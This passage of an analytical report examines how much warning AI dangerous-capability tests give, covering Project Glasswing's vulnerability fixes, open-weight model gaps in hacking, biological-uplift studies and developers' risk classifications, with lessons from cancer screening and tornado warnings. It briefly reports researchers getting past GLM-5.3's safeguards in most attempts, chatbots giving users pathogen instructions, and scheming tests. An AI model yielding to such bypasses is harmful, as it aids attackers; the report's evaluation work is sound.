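Project Glasswing is the clearest case in this record of people acting on a warning before the event they feared. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

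The Firefox results are the closest to a controlled comparison. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, though the two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model. Mozilla had fixed all 271 by 22 May, at least ten weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, but it would have found some of them later by other means.

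Progress has been slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the dashboard's figures for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
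| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of fixed flaws doubled, the backlog tripled, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average covers only completed fixes, and maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Average lead times also leave out fine-tuning runs with no alarm.

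Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix, so the true number of fixes is higher than its count. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and some of those will be mistaken. In June the security company VulnCheck noted that the dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had counted 88 public advisories. The list also omitted the one flaw with a public identifier in the April announcement. The November version includes that flaw and many more.

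Publishing a fix for a flaw can help attackers until users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack from a fix that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A count of published fixes therefore overstates how many users are protected on a given day.

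Some of the work would also have happened without Glasswing. In three weeks, business customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. An estimate of how much protection Glasswing added should count these fixes as work that would have happened anyway, unless the publicity around Mythos Preview prompted them, as Anthropic suggests it did for many organisations.

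Nobody yet knows how much harm Glasswing prevented. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in a successful attack.

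A September with few incidents could mean that Glasswing worked, that the danger was exaggerated, or that attackers needed more time. In medical screening, the first explanation would correspond to a cure and the second to overdiagnosis, but here there is no unscreened group to help tell them apart. An October with many disclosed flaws would be just as hard to interpret, because defenders with better tools also find and disclose more flaws, so disclosures can rise while software is becoming safer.

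### Counting to a downloadable model instead

Because incidents are hard to interpret, some analysts instead use the date when an open-weight model matches the best closed one. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot block suspicious users or withdraw it, as the developer of a closed model can. AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the strongest closed models.

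With this end point, the interval can be measured even when the warning works, because defenders' fixes don't stop another company from releasing a model. If the end point were an attack, preventing it would leave no date to count to. But because the release can happen whatever defenders do, the interval can't show whether the warning did any good. It measures only how much time people had, so someone still has to find out how they used it.

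The date of the match depends on which evidence is used. On 29 June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) passed on a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, equalled Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 well below that level, closer to Opus 4.5 and 4.6. GLM-5.3 came out four to five months after the Mythos announcement, and a US government assessment of its hacking ability followed on 17 September, 163 days after the announcement. In June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One such model arrived within three months, though the prediction was about many companies.

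The danger also depends on a model's safeguards, as well as its ability. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, while the same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but the nonprofit SaferAI found something similar in the previous model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

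### A gap of six months or three

Two published estimates of the open-model gap differ by a factor of two or more, but both can be right because they measure different things. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days, or about three months.

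| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability | 93 days |

Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI also found open models further behind in hacking than overall, with a gap of only four months on its own general index. AISI tested one open model, GLM-5.2, in two ways. On short tasks it performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but in simulated attacks on whole networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. But a real attacker would need the model to carry out many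 steps in sequence, so the longer gap may be more relevant.

*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind the frontier on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models train on public questions, deliberately or not, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

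The two estimates also concern different open models: Epoch AI's is for GLM-5.3, and Raschka's is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 4 November, after Epoch AI had published. Raschka compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. For Kimi that was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The gap was therefore 64 days on 4 November, and it grew to 93 by 3 December only because another 29 days passed without a better open model. If a new best open model came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind the closed model it matched, the gap would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109, but comparing only release dates would always give 64.

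Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months also needs a starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, when the strongest announced models were of Opus 4.6's generation at best. Counting back from the estimate's publication on 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. Depending on which date they used, defenders would reach opposite conclusions about whether Mythos-level hacking is now available to everyone.

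The count also depends on whether it includes restricted models. Raschka leaves them out and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Amazon's open model Ergo came out on 1 December, 175 days behind Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview, a restricted model, would already have scored as high in April, the gap to the first model with that ability was at least 238 days. Raschka's rule suits questions about what customers can buy, but for hacking the restricted model matters more because defenders in Project Glasswing were already using it.

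Finally, a gap can be measured only after an open model has caught up. Suppose open models matched three closed models after 3, 4 and 5 months and still haven't matched a fourth after 10. The average gap for the three matched models is 4 months, but the average for all four will be at least 5.5. The missing cases are likely to be the largest jumps in capability, which defenders most need to prepare for. AISI warned in July that the short gap for GLM-5.2 did not show how soon open models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

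Defenders need the gap to be longer than the time they need to fix flaws. The software industry normally keeps a newly found flaw secret for 90 days so that maintainers can fix it, which is longer than Kimi's 64-day gap at release. Even Epoch AI's longer estimate may not give open-source projects enough time. By 2 November, maintainers had had at least 164 days to deal with the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them.

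## Biological weapons tests: warnings with no event to count from

For hacking, analysts can measure the time from a test result to a break-in or to the release of an open model. For biological weapons, they have no attack to use as an endpoint. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, still treats a major attack with AI help as a future event. Developers have raised several alarms about biological weapons since 2025, but the only dated events that follow those alarms are the developers' own decisions.

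### The tripwire study of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that the company hoped could serve as a "tripwire" to signal the need for caution and further tests. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages of making and using a biological weapon. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

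Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI set a score of 8 as its threshold for greater concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but those differences weren't significant either. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", meaning improvement over what people can do with the internet alone.

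Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this conclusion might overstate the results. The trial was too small to support the words "at most". With 25 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations or larger for researchers to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and correcting for many comparisons raises that threshold. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else and so needed no correction. The same answers could therefore have set off an alarm in January 2024 under one statistical rule but not another.

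OpenAI noted that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, but a missed warning about a weapon could do far more harm than a false one. It also said that nobody yet knew how much uplift would be dangerous.

### Alarms by decision

The warnings came the following year. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The safeguards included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed this protection, and said it might remove or adjust the measures if further tests showed that it didn't.

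Eight weeks later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which Fortune (2025) described as the company's first product rated High for biological risk. A model rated High could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. OpenAI rated it High because its previous models were already "on the cusp", and it reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model over the threshold. It gave the same explanation for its rating of GPT-5's reasoning version.

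Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

| Model | Classification | How certain the company was |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 protections | had not determined whether they were needed |
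| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High | no definitive evidence |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | much less clear about CB-2 than for earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1, below CB-2 | "some uncertainty" |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's assessments of those models. In November 2026 the company released Fable 5.2 with biology safeguards to everyone, and offered the same underlying model without some of those safeguards to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Tokenfeed reports that even OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, now has a High rating in biology.

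If an analyst takes the January 2024 study as the signal and the companies' classifications as the event, the warning time is 477 days for Anthropic and 533 for OpenAI. Both classifications took effect on the day a product came out, so delaying ChatGPT agent by a month would have added a month to OpenAI's figure without changing what the model could do. Classifying a model cautiously also shortens the interval. If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence, it would have classified ChatGPT agent later, and its 2024 study would appear to have given more warning.

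In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model had the dangerous ability, and by September 2026 it judged that a model did have it. An analyst who counts only the firmer statement could date the event more than 15 months later than one who counts the first. Astra similarly had two dates for the same hacking threshold.

The date of the warning can be moved just as easily, by choosing a different test. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the average human score of 40 per cent, including GPT-4o, released 14 months before ChatGPT agent. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, every model, including ChatGPT agent, scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. If the warning threshold were the human score, models would have crossed it by May 2024 on the virology test, had anyone run it then, but would still not have crossed it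 in July 2025 on the protocol test.

Anthropic's preparations are better evidence that a warning was useful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger standard, but the company started work on it because later models might. The protections were ready when Opus 4 came out. If Anthropic would otherwise have started only after Opus 4's own tests, the difference between the two starting dates is a protection gain, and measuring it does not require an attack.

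### An interval that is still running

An interval is *right-censored* when it has not ended before observation stops, so the researcher knows only that it is longer than the time observed. In the fine-tuning runs, by contrast, the danger had appeared, at an unknown time between two checks.

Leaving out unfinished intervals makes the average too short, as with the gap for open models. In a hypothetical set of five warnings, three were followed by attacks after 6, 10 and 14 months, and the other two have had no attack after 20 and 30 months.

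| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three finished intervals | 10 months |
| Median of all five | 14 months |
| Mean of all five | at least 16 months |
| Mean of all five, if an attack is equally likely in any month | about 27 months |

The median is exact because both unfinished intervals have already passed 14 months. The figure in the last row is the total months of waiting, 80, divided by the number of attacks, 3. The mean of the finished intervals is the easiest to calculate and the lowest of the four. It also can't exceed the age of the oldest warning, so it tends to grow as the records get longer, even if the tests stay the same.

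In biology there are no finished intervals. The table below counts the days from three possible signals to 15 October 2026, when the Belfer Center's paper came out. The last column gives the average wait at which there would have been a 95 per cent chance of an attack by that date, again assuming that an attack is equally likely on any day.

| Signal | Days without a major attack | Shortest plausible average wait |
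|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study, 31 January 2024 | 988 | 330 days |
| ASL-3 protections, 22 May 2025 | 511 | 171 days |
| ChatGPT agent rated High, 17 July 2025 | 455 | 152 days |

The 511 days without an event are evidence against an average wait of less than about six months, but they barely help distinguish an average of two years from one of two hundred years. Counting from the 2024 study instead nearly doubles the number of days without an event, although OpenAI itself did not treat that study's result as an alarm.

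The count will keep rising until there is an attack, whether the early tests gave a real warning or a false alarm, so a higher count isn't evidence that they warned further ahead. A long wait isn't good evidence of a false alarm either when attacks are rare anyway. Suppose there would be one major biological attack every 30 years without AI, and that AI help, if the danger is real, raises this to one every 10. The chance of 511 days without an attack is 95 per cent without the danger and 87 per cent with it. Someone who began with even odds that the danger was real should now put it at 48 per cent. It would take about 16 years without an attack to bring that down to 25 per cent.

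### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

The absence of an attack so far has at least three possible explanations. The warnings may have been early, with an attack still to come. They may have been false, because the models don't help enough to matter or because hardly anyone wants to use them this way. Or the safeguards may have prevented an attack.

Successful safeguards make a good test look inaccurate. Suppose that 12 of 20 warnings concern real dangers and 8 are false, and that safeguards prevent 9 of the 12 attacks. Anyone who looks only at the outcomes will conclude that the 17 warnings with no subsequent attack, or 85 per cent, were false, when the true share is 40 per cent. If the safeguards improve and prevent 11 attacks, the apparent share rises to 95 per cent.

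Other evidence can help to tell the explanations apart:

| Evidence | Warning was early | Warning was false | Safeguards worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with an unrestricted model, in a real laboratory | do better, or soon will | do no better, or few would ever try | do better |
| Serious attempts to misuse guarded models | few so far | few, or the answers make no difference | several, and the safeguards stop them |
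| Equally able models without safeguards, widely available for years | an attack eventually | no increase in attacks | an attack fairly soon |

Few results exist for the first row. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. This result is clearer than OpenAI's from 2024, but a written plan is still a precursor to anything a person could do in a laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with only eight participants and basic procedures, and Claude gave no measurable uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which suggests that hands-on skill may be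 less of an obstacle than many people think, but also left Claude little room to help. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger study of whether AI helps non-experts carry out expert-level laboratory work.

OpenAI's system card also gives sceptics some support. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted ChatGPT agent. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. They also thought some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

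### Caution and scepticism

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers noticed that detailed instructions were easier to find online than they had expected, yet bioterrorism has remained historically rare. Something other than information must have been holding people back, and OpenAI suggested laboratory access and expertise. A sceptic can argue that, if so, a model that mainly supplies information does not remove the main barrier, and the alarms don't indicate a meaningful rise in risk.

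I find this persuasive for a model that works like a better search engine, but much less so for one that can correct a person's mistakes as they work, because that model also supplies expertise.

Anthropic adds that laboratory equipment and materials have become cheaper and easier to obtain, so barriers that stopped people in the past may not last.

The cautious view rests on the size of the possible harm, since an engineered outbreak could spread far beyond its target. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. False alarms do harm too, because filters also block legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

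Evidence about real attempts is mixed. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hundreds of users had asked chatbots for help with dangerous pathogens and that some received detailed instructions. Safeguards therefore can't fully explain why there has been no attack, unless those users were only curious or the instructions were useless to them.

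In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, and said it had banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI*. The cases show that there was activity for safeguards and monitoring to stop. But CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the users were scientists, so the cases don't confirm the warning about novices. None of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic also decides what to look for and which cases to publish, so a blocked attempt is another event that the tester declares.

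Some misuse might never lead to a public event. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who wants to keep such models from researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because those states continue to develop biological weapons. A secret state programme could benefit from a model for years while the count of days without a public event kept rising.

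### Naming the event in advance

Describing the event beforehand is one way to stop testers from choosing it afterwards. The Belfer Center's paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. The paper was published before any such attack, so its predictions cannot have been fitted to the outcome. A developer also cannot move the event to an earlier date by reclassifying a model.

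The predictions concern how an attack will happen, so nobody can fully score them until one does. Until then, they can't show whether the biology warnings were early, false or successful. The first attack could also be a cyberattack, which would count as the paper's event but leave the interval for biology without an end date.

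## What evaluation reports should correct and state

The table compares eight cases. In seven of them, an event has ended the lead time, though often not the event people wanted to know about. For biological weapons, no event has ended it yet.

| Case | What started the clock | What stopped it | Main distortion | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | diagnosis | death, or end of follow-up | survival includes lead time | benefit looks too large | count deaths from the date of invitation, or subtract an estimated lead time |
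| Prostate and multi-cancer tests | positive blood test | symptoms, or death from another cause | some tumours would never have caused symptoms | survival looks too long; average lead time can go either way | count deaths among everyone in the trial |
| Epic sepsis alarm | alarm | formal criteria for sepsis | doctors had often acted already | warning looks too long | stop the clock at the first order for tests or treatment |
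| Apollo's scheming tests | writing of the precursor tests | publication of the direct tests | dates depend on when staff wrote the tests | either way | run both tests on the same models |
| Fine-tuning monitor | first flag | first checkpoint over the danger threshold | nobody sees what happens between checks | either way, by up to 10 steps | give a range and list every run |
| Simulated testing budgets | crossing of the danger threshold | first test that detects it | the average leaves out undetected crossings | delay looks too short | include them |
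| AI hacking | test result or announcement | incident, or release of an open model | several dates fit each end | either way | choose one pair in advance and show the others |
| Biological weapons tests | test result | no attack so far, only companies' own decisions | companies choose the dates of their decisions | either way | name an outside event and report the wait as unfinished |

Some of these distortions lengthen the reported warning time and others shorten it, so subtracting a standard percentage can't correct a published figure. The right correction depends on which events were used to mark the start and end of the warning period.

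No published standard seems to require AI developers to give this information. The closest is STREAM, a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. Developers who follow it state which results would show a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues mention time to prepare safeguards as one reason to publish test results, but their checklist has no item on warning time. The corrections below would fill that gap, and evaluators can apply them in order.

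### Fix the signal, the event and the thresholds first

Evaluators should publish a dated document before testing starts that states the threshold, the definition of the event and the exact version of the test. If they set the threshold after they know the dates, they can tune it to give almost any warning time.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. None of the three reports specified what concrete results would overturn its conclusions about what the model could do.

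Which model raises the first alarm depends as much on the version of the test as on the threshold. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the earlier o1. The organisation that wrote the test later used a harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the harder version would have raised its first alarm at o3, but the easier version would already have raised one at o1.

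Howe shows the benefit of setting the rules before testing. He published his forecasting rule, then scored it once on new training runs. The forecast intervals contained the true date in 10 of 10 runs with one new set-up and 9 of 10 with another. An earlier alarm of his had seemed much better, with a lead of 34,200 steps, but on new runs it went off when no ability followed. It turned out to be reacting largely to changes he had made to the training. He also learned to define the event by a fixed score, because when he defined it as half of a run's own maximum, one abnormal score late in training was enough to make the date wrong.

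The drawback is that evaluators can no longer quietly fix a bad threshold, though they can still change it openly by publishing the old result beside the new one. In biology, some details may be too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing those details to an independent body and publishing its statement instead.

### Run rival tests on the same models

To compare two tests fairly, evaluators should back-test them on the same models, as Apollo Research did. They should set every test to the same false alarm rate. They should also include two simple baselines, a general index of ability and an alarm that fires at random, because a specialised test that can't beat them adds nothing.

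An ordinary accuracy score such as AUROC is a poor way to choose an early-warning monitor. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 monitors by AUROC on one set of responses, then by how much of the run-up to a failure each monitor flagged on another set. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. Using the run-up measure on both sets gave a correlation of 0.94.

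A test that does best in a back-test may also stop warning in advance when conditions change. On prompts from new sources, De Negri and colleagues' simpler monitors for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every failure, and false alarms stayed below 1 per cent. But the share of first alarms that came before the failure was lower than on familiar sources, falling from 59 to 20 per cent for Llama and from 26 to 12 per cent for Mistral. Howe's alarm, which he had tuned to avoid false alarms, had a typical lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs and zero on runs with a different training recipe.

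Evaluators therefore need to repeat the back-test as models change. That takes computing time, and developers have to keep their old models in working order.

### Estimate recognition time and subtract delays

The next step is to estimate when people would have noticed the danger without the test. Yang and colleagues sort their proxies for doctors' recognition into four kinds, which the table adapts to an AI company.

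| Kind of proxy | Example in an AI company | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | first message voicing concern | many worries never reach writing |
| Investigation | request for extra tests | some tests are routine |
| Action | limits on who can use the model | comes late |
| Formal record | incident report | may come weeks later |

As with hospital data, evaluators should choose a main proxy in advance and report the range of estimates from the others. If they find no trace of any proxy before an event, they should say so, since a missing message doesn't prove that nobody was worried. This requires searching old messages, and staff who expect such searches may put less in writing.

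A test result also takes time to reach the people who must act on it. Yang and colleagues distinguish the time when a nurse takes a blood sample, the time when the laboratory has a result and the time when a doctor can see it. An AI company has similar dates for running a test, scoring it, telling managers and telling the public. What remains for building safeguards is:

time left = reported lead time − reporting delay − decision delay

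An evaluation report should state separately how much warning a test gave the developer's staff and how much it gave the public. Anthropic's staff knew about Mythos Preview's hacking ability at least 38 days before the public did. Reporting both figures would take little work because the company already has the dates, but it may not want to publish them.

### Count missed events and report false alarms

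American weather forecasters have counted their misses for decades. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service measured lead time from the warning to the start of the tornado, and gave a tornado zero minutes if the warning came late or never. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, show that the official average was therefore a product:

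official lead time = share of tornadoes warned in advance × average lead time for those tornadoes

Forecasters warned of 26 per cent of tornadoes in advance in 1986 and 70 per cent in 2011. The average lead time for those tornadoes was 18.8 minutes over the whole period, with no clear trend. The official figure, which counts each missed tornado as zero minutes, would have risen from about 5 minutes to 13 because forecasters missed fewer tornadoes, even though their warnings came no earlier. An average that counts misses is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the share of events detected in advance and the average lead time for those events.

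Leaving out the misses has a larger effect. Lynch (2026), in *Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds*, gives the current lead time as about 15 minutes. Brooks and Correia found a similar average, 15.6 minutes, for tornadoes warned in advance from 2012 to 2016. Counting tornadoes without advance warning as zero lowers that average to about 8 minutes.

Even a careful agency can leave an outdated definition in its public documents. Since October 2007, the National Weather Service has calculated a lead time for every minute that a tornado is on the ground and averaged the results. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that public documents still described the old method. Their example is a Texas tornado that lasted 16 minutes, with a warning issued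 7 minutes after it touched down. The old method gives a lead time of zero. The new method divides the tornado into 17 one-minute points. The last ten have lead times of 0 to 9 minutes, so the average is 45/17, or 2.65 minutes, even though the warning came after the tornado had started. Across all tornadoes since 2017, the change made the average lead time 12 per cent longer.

Canada's weather service aims to give at least 10 minutes of notice for 60 per cent of tornadoes, rather than aiming for an average notice time. It gave that much notice for 20.7 per cent in 2023 and 2024, according to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025). The project still gave the service 60.7 points out of 100, apparently because it scores each result as a fraction of the official target. The share of cases with enough warning would also be a good measure for AI tests,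 because safeguards that are only half built when a danger arrives may protect nobody. Evaluators should report that share rather than a grade.

Counting only misses would reward a forecaster who issued a warning every day. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. People there may have learned to ignore the warnings.

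An AI evaluator first has to decide when an alarm counts as false. Howe separates training runs that ended too early to develop an ability from runs that never could have developed it. An alarm in a run that ended early may have been right, so only the second group gives a reliable count of false alarms. Nobody can create such a group for real-world attacks, so evaluators need a deadline, such as 24 months without an event, after which an alarm counts as false. Any deadline is somewhat arbitrary and delays the count.

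### Keep unfinished cases and try other dates

Reports should list an alarm that has not yet reached its deadline as unfinished, for example as "at least 8 months", because dropping it or inventing an end date would bias the average. The count should run only to the last time somebody checked. Yang and colleagues apply this rule to patients. If reviewers last checked a record at noon and found nothing, they can't assume that nothing had changed by evening. Similarly, a developer who last tested for a dangerous behaviour in March can't report in December that it has not appeared. Under these rules, many results will be minimums.

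Evaluators should then recalculate the warning time with other reasonable dates at each end, such as the loose threshold, the strict threshold and the day of publication. Careful people can disagree about when even a simple event began. De Negri and colleagues had an AI model mark the point at which each response began to repeat itself, then checked its work by hand. They confirmed nearly all the failures but moved the starting point in 8 to 26 per cent of them, depending on the set of responses. Because readers may quote the longest of several results, the report should first give the one based on the pair of dates the evaluator chose in advance.

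### Record what people did with the warning

A report should also state when staff decided to act, started work and had safeguards ready, and estimate when the safeguards would have been ready without the test. Companies may resist disclosing these dates because they reveal how fast the companies respond.

Weather agencies have decades of data on lead times, but it's still unclear whether longer ones save lives. Simmons and Sutter (2008), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002. Warnings cut injuries by more than 40 per cent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but beyond that, tornadoes killed more people than they would have with no warning. That result depends on five tornadoes, so it may be due to chance. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons worried that longer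 notice might encourage people to take risks such as trying to outrun the storm by car, but the researchers had no information on how the victims died.

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain extended the data to 2023 and found no significant relationship between lead time and whether a tornado killed anyone. Since October 2007, about 2 per cent of tornadoes with a warning have been deadly, compared with 0.8 per cent of those without. The warnings are unlikely to be the cause, because forecasters find strong tornadoes easier to predict, and 93 per cent of the deadly tornadoes they warned of were strong. Similarly, if an AI test works best on the most dangerous models, incidents could be more common after its alarms than without them, even when the alarms help.

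Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has no official measure of lives saved and no data on how the public responds to warnings. Staff said that they have little control over what a tornado does, and that losses vary too much from year to year to be a useful measure. Bewley and colleagues replied that other agencies in this position publish measures of outcomes alongside measures of their own work. An AI company has an easier task, because it can at least record when it put its own safeguards in place.

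### An invented report, corrected

Suppose an AI company tests its models for an ability that attackers could use, and six attacks follow. The test gave warning of four and missed two. Outside organisations take six months to build the safeguards, and they learn of each result when the company publishes it, a month after the test. The table gives the dates for the four attacks that had a warning, in months before each attack.

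| | Positive test | Publication | First public concern | First official inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Attack B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Attack C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Attack D | 12 | 11 | 9 | 4 |

The company's press release gives an average warning of 6 months. Each correction reduces it:

| Measure | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a warning | (2 + 4 + 6 + 12) / 4 | 6 months |
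| All attacks, misses as zero | (2 + 4 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 0) / 6 | 4 months |
| All attacks, from publication | (1 + 3 + 5 + 11 + 0 + 0) / 6 | 3.3 months |
| Gain over the first official inquiry | (0 + 1 + 2 + 7 + 0 + 0) / 6 | 1.7 months |
| Gain over the first public concern | (0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 6 | 0.5 months |

The month of delay shortens the notice only for the four warned attacks, because a missed attack had no notice. In the last two rows, a warning that came after people had already noticed the danger counts as zero notice.

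Only attack D came at least six months after publication, so one attack in six had enough warning. Counting from the test date would add attack C, making it two in six. If the safeguards took three months to build, three attacks in six would have had enough warning. The average of 3.3 months does not show how many attacks had enough warning.

The outside organisations started work a month after publication and had the safeguards ready four months before attack D. If the first public concern would have prompted them to start without the test, they would have finished three months before the attack, so the protection gain is one month. If they would have waited for the official inquiry, they would have finished two months after the attack, so the gain is six months. In the second case only, the safeguards were ready in time because of the test.

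The test also raised five alarms that have not been followed by an attack. Three are more than 24 months old and count as false. The other two are 8 and 15 months old and may still prove right, so between a third and just over half of the test's nine alarms were false.

### Why the Duffy correction rarely transfers

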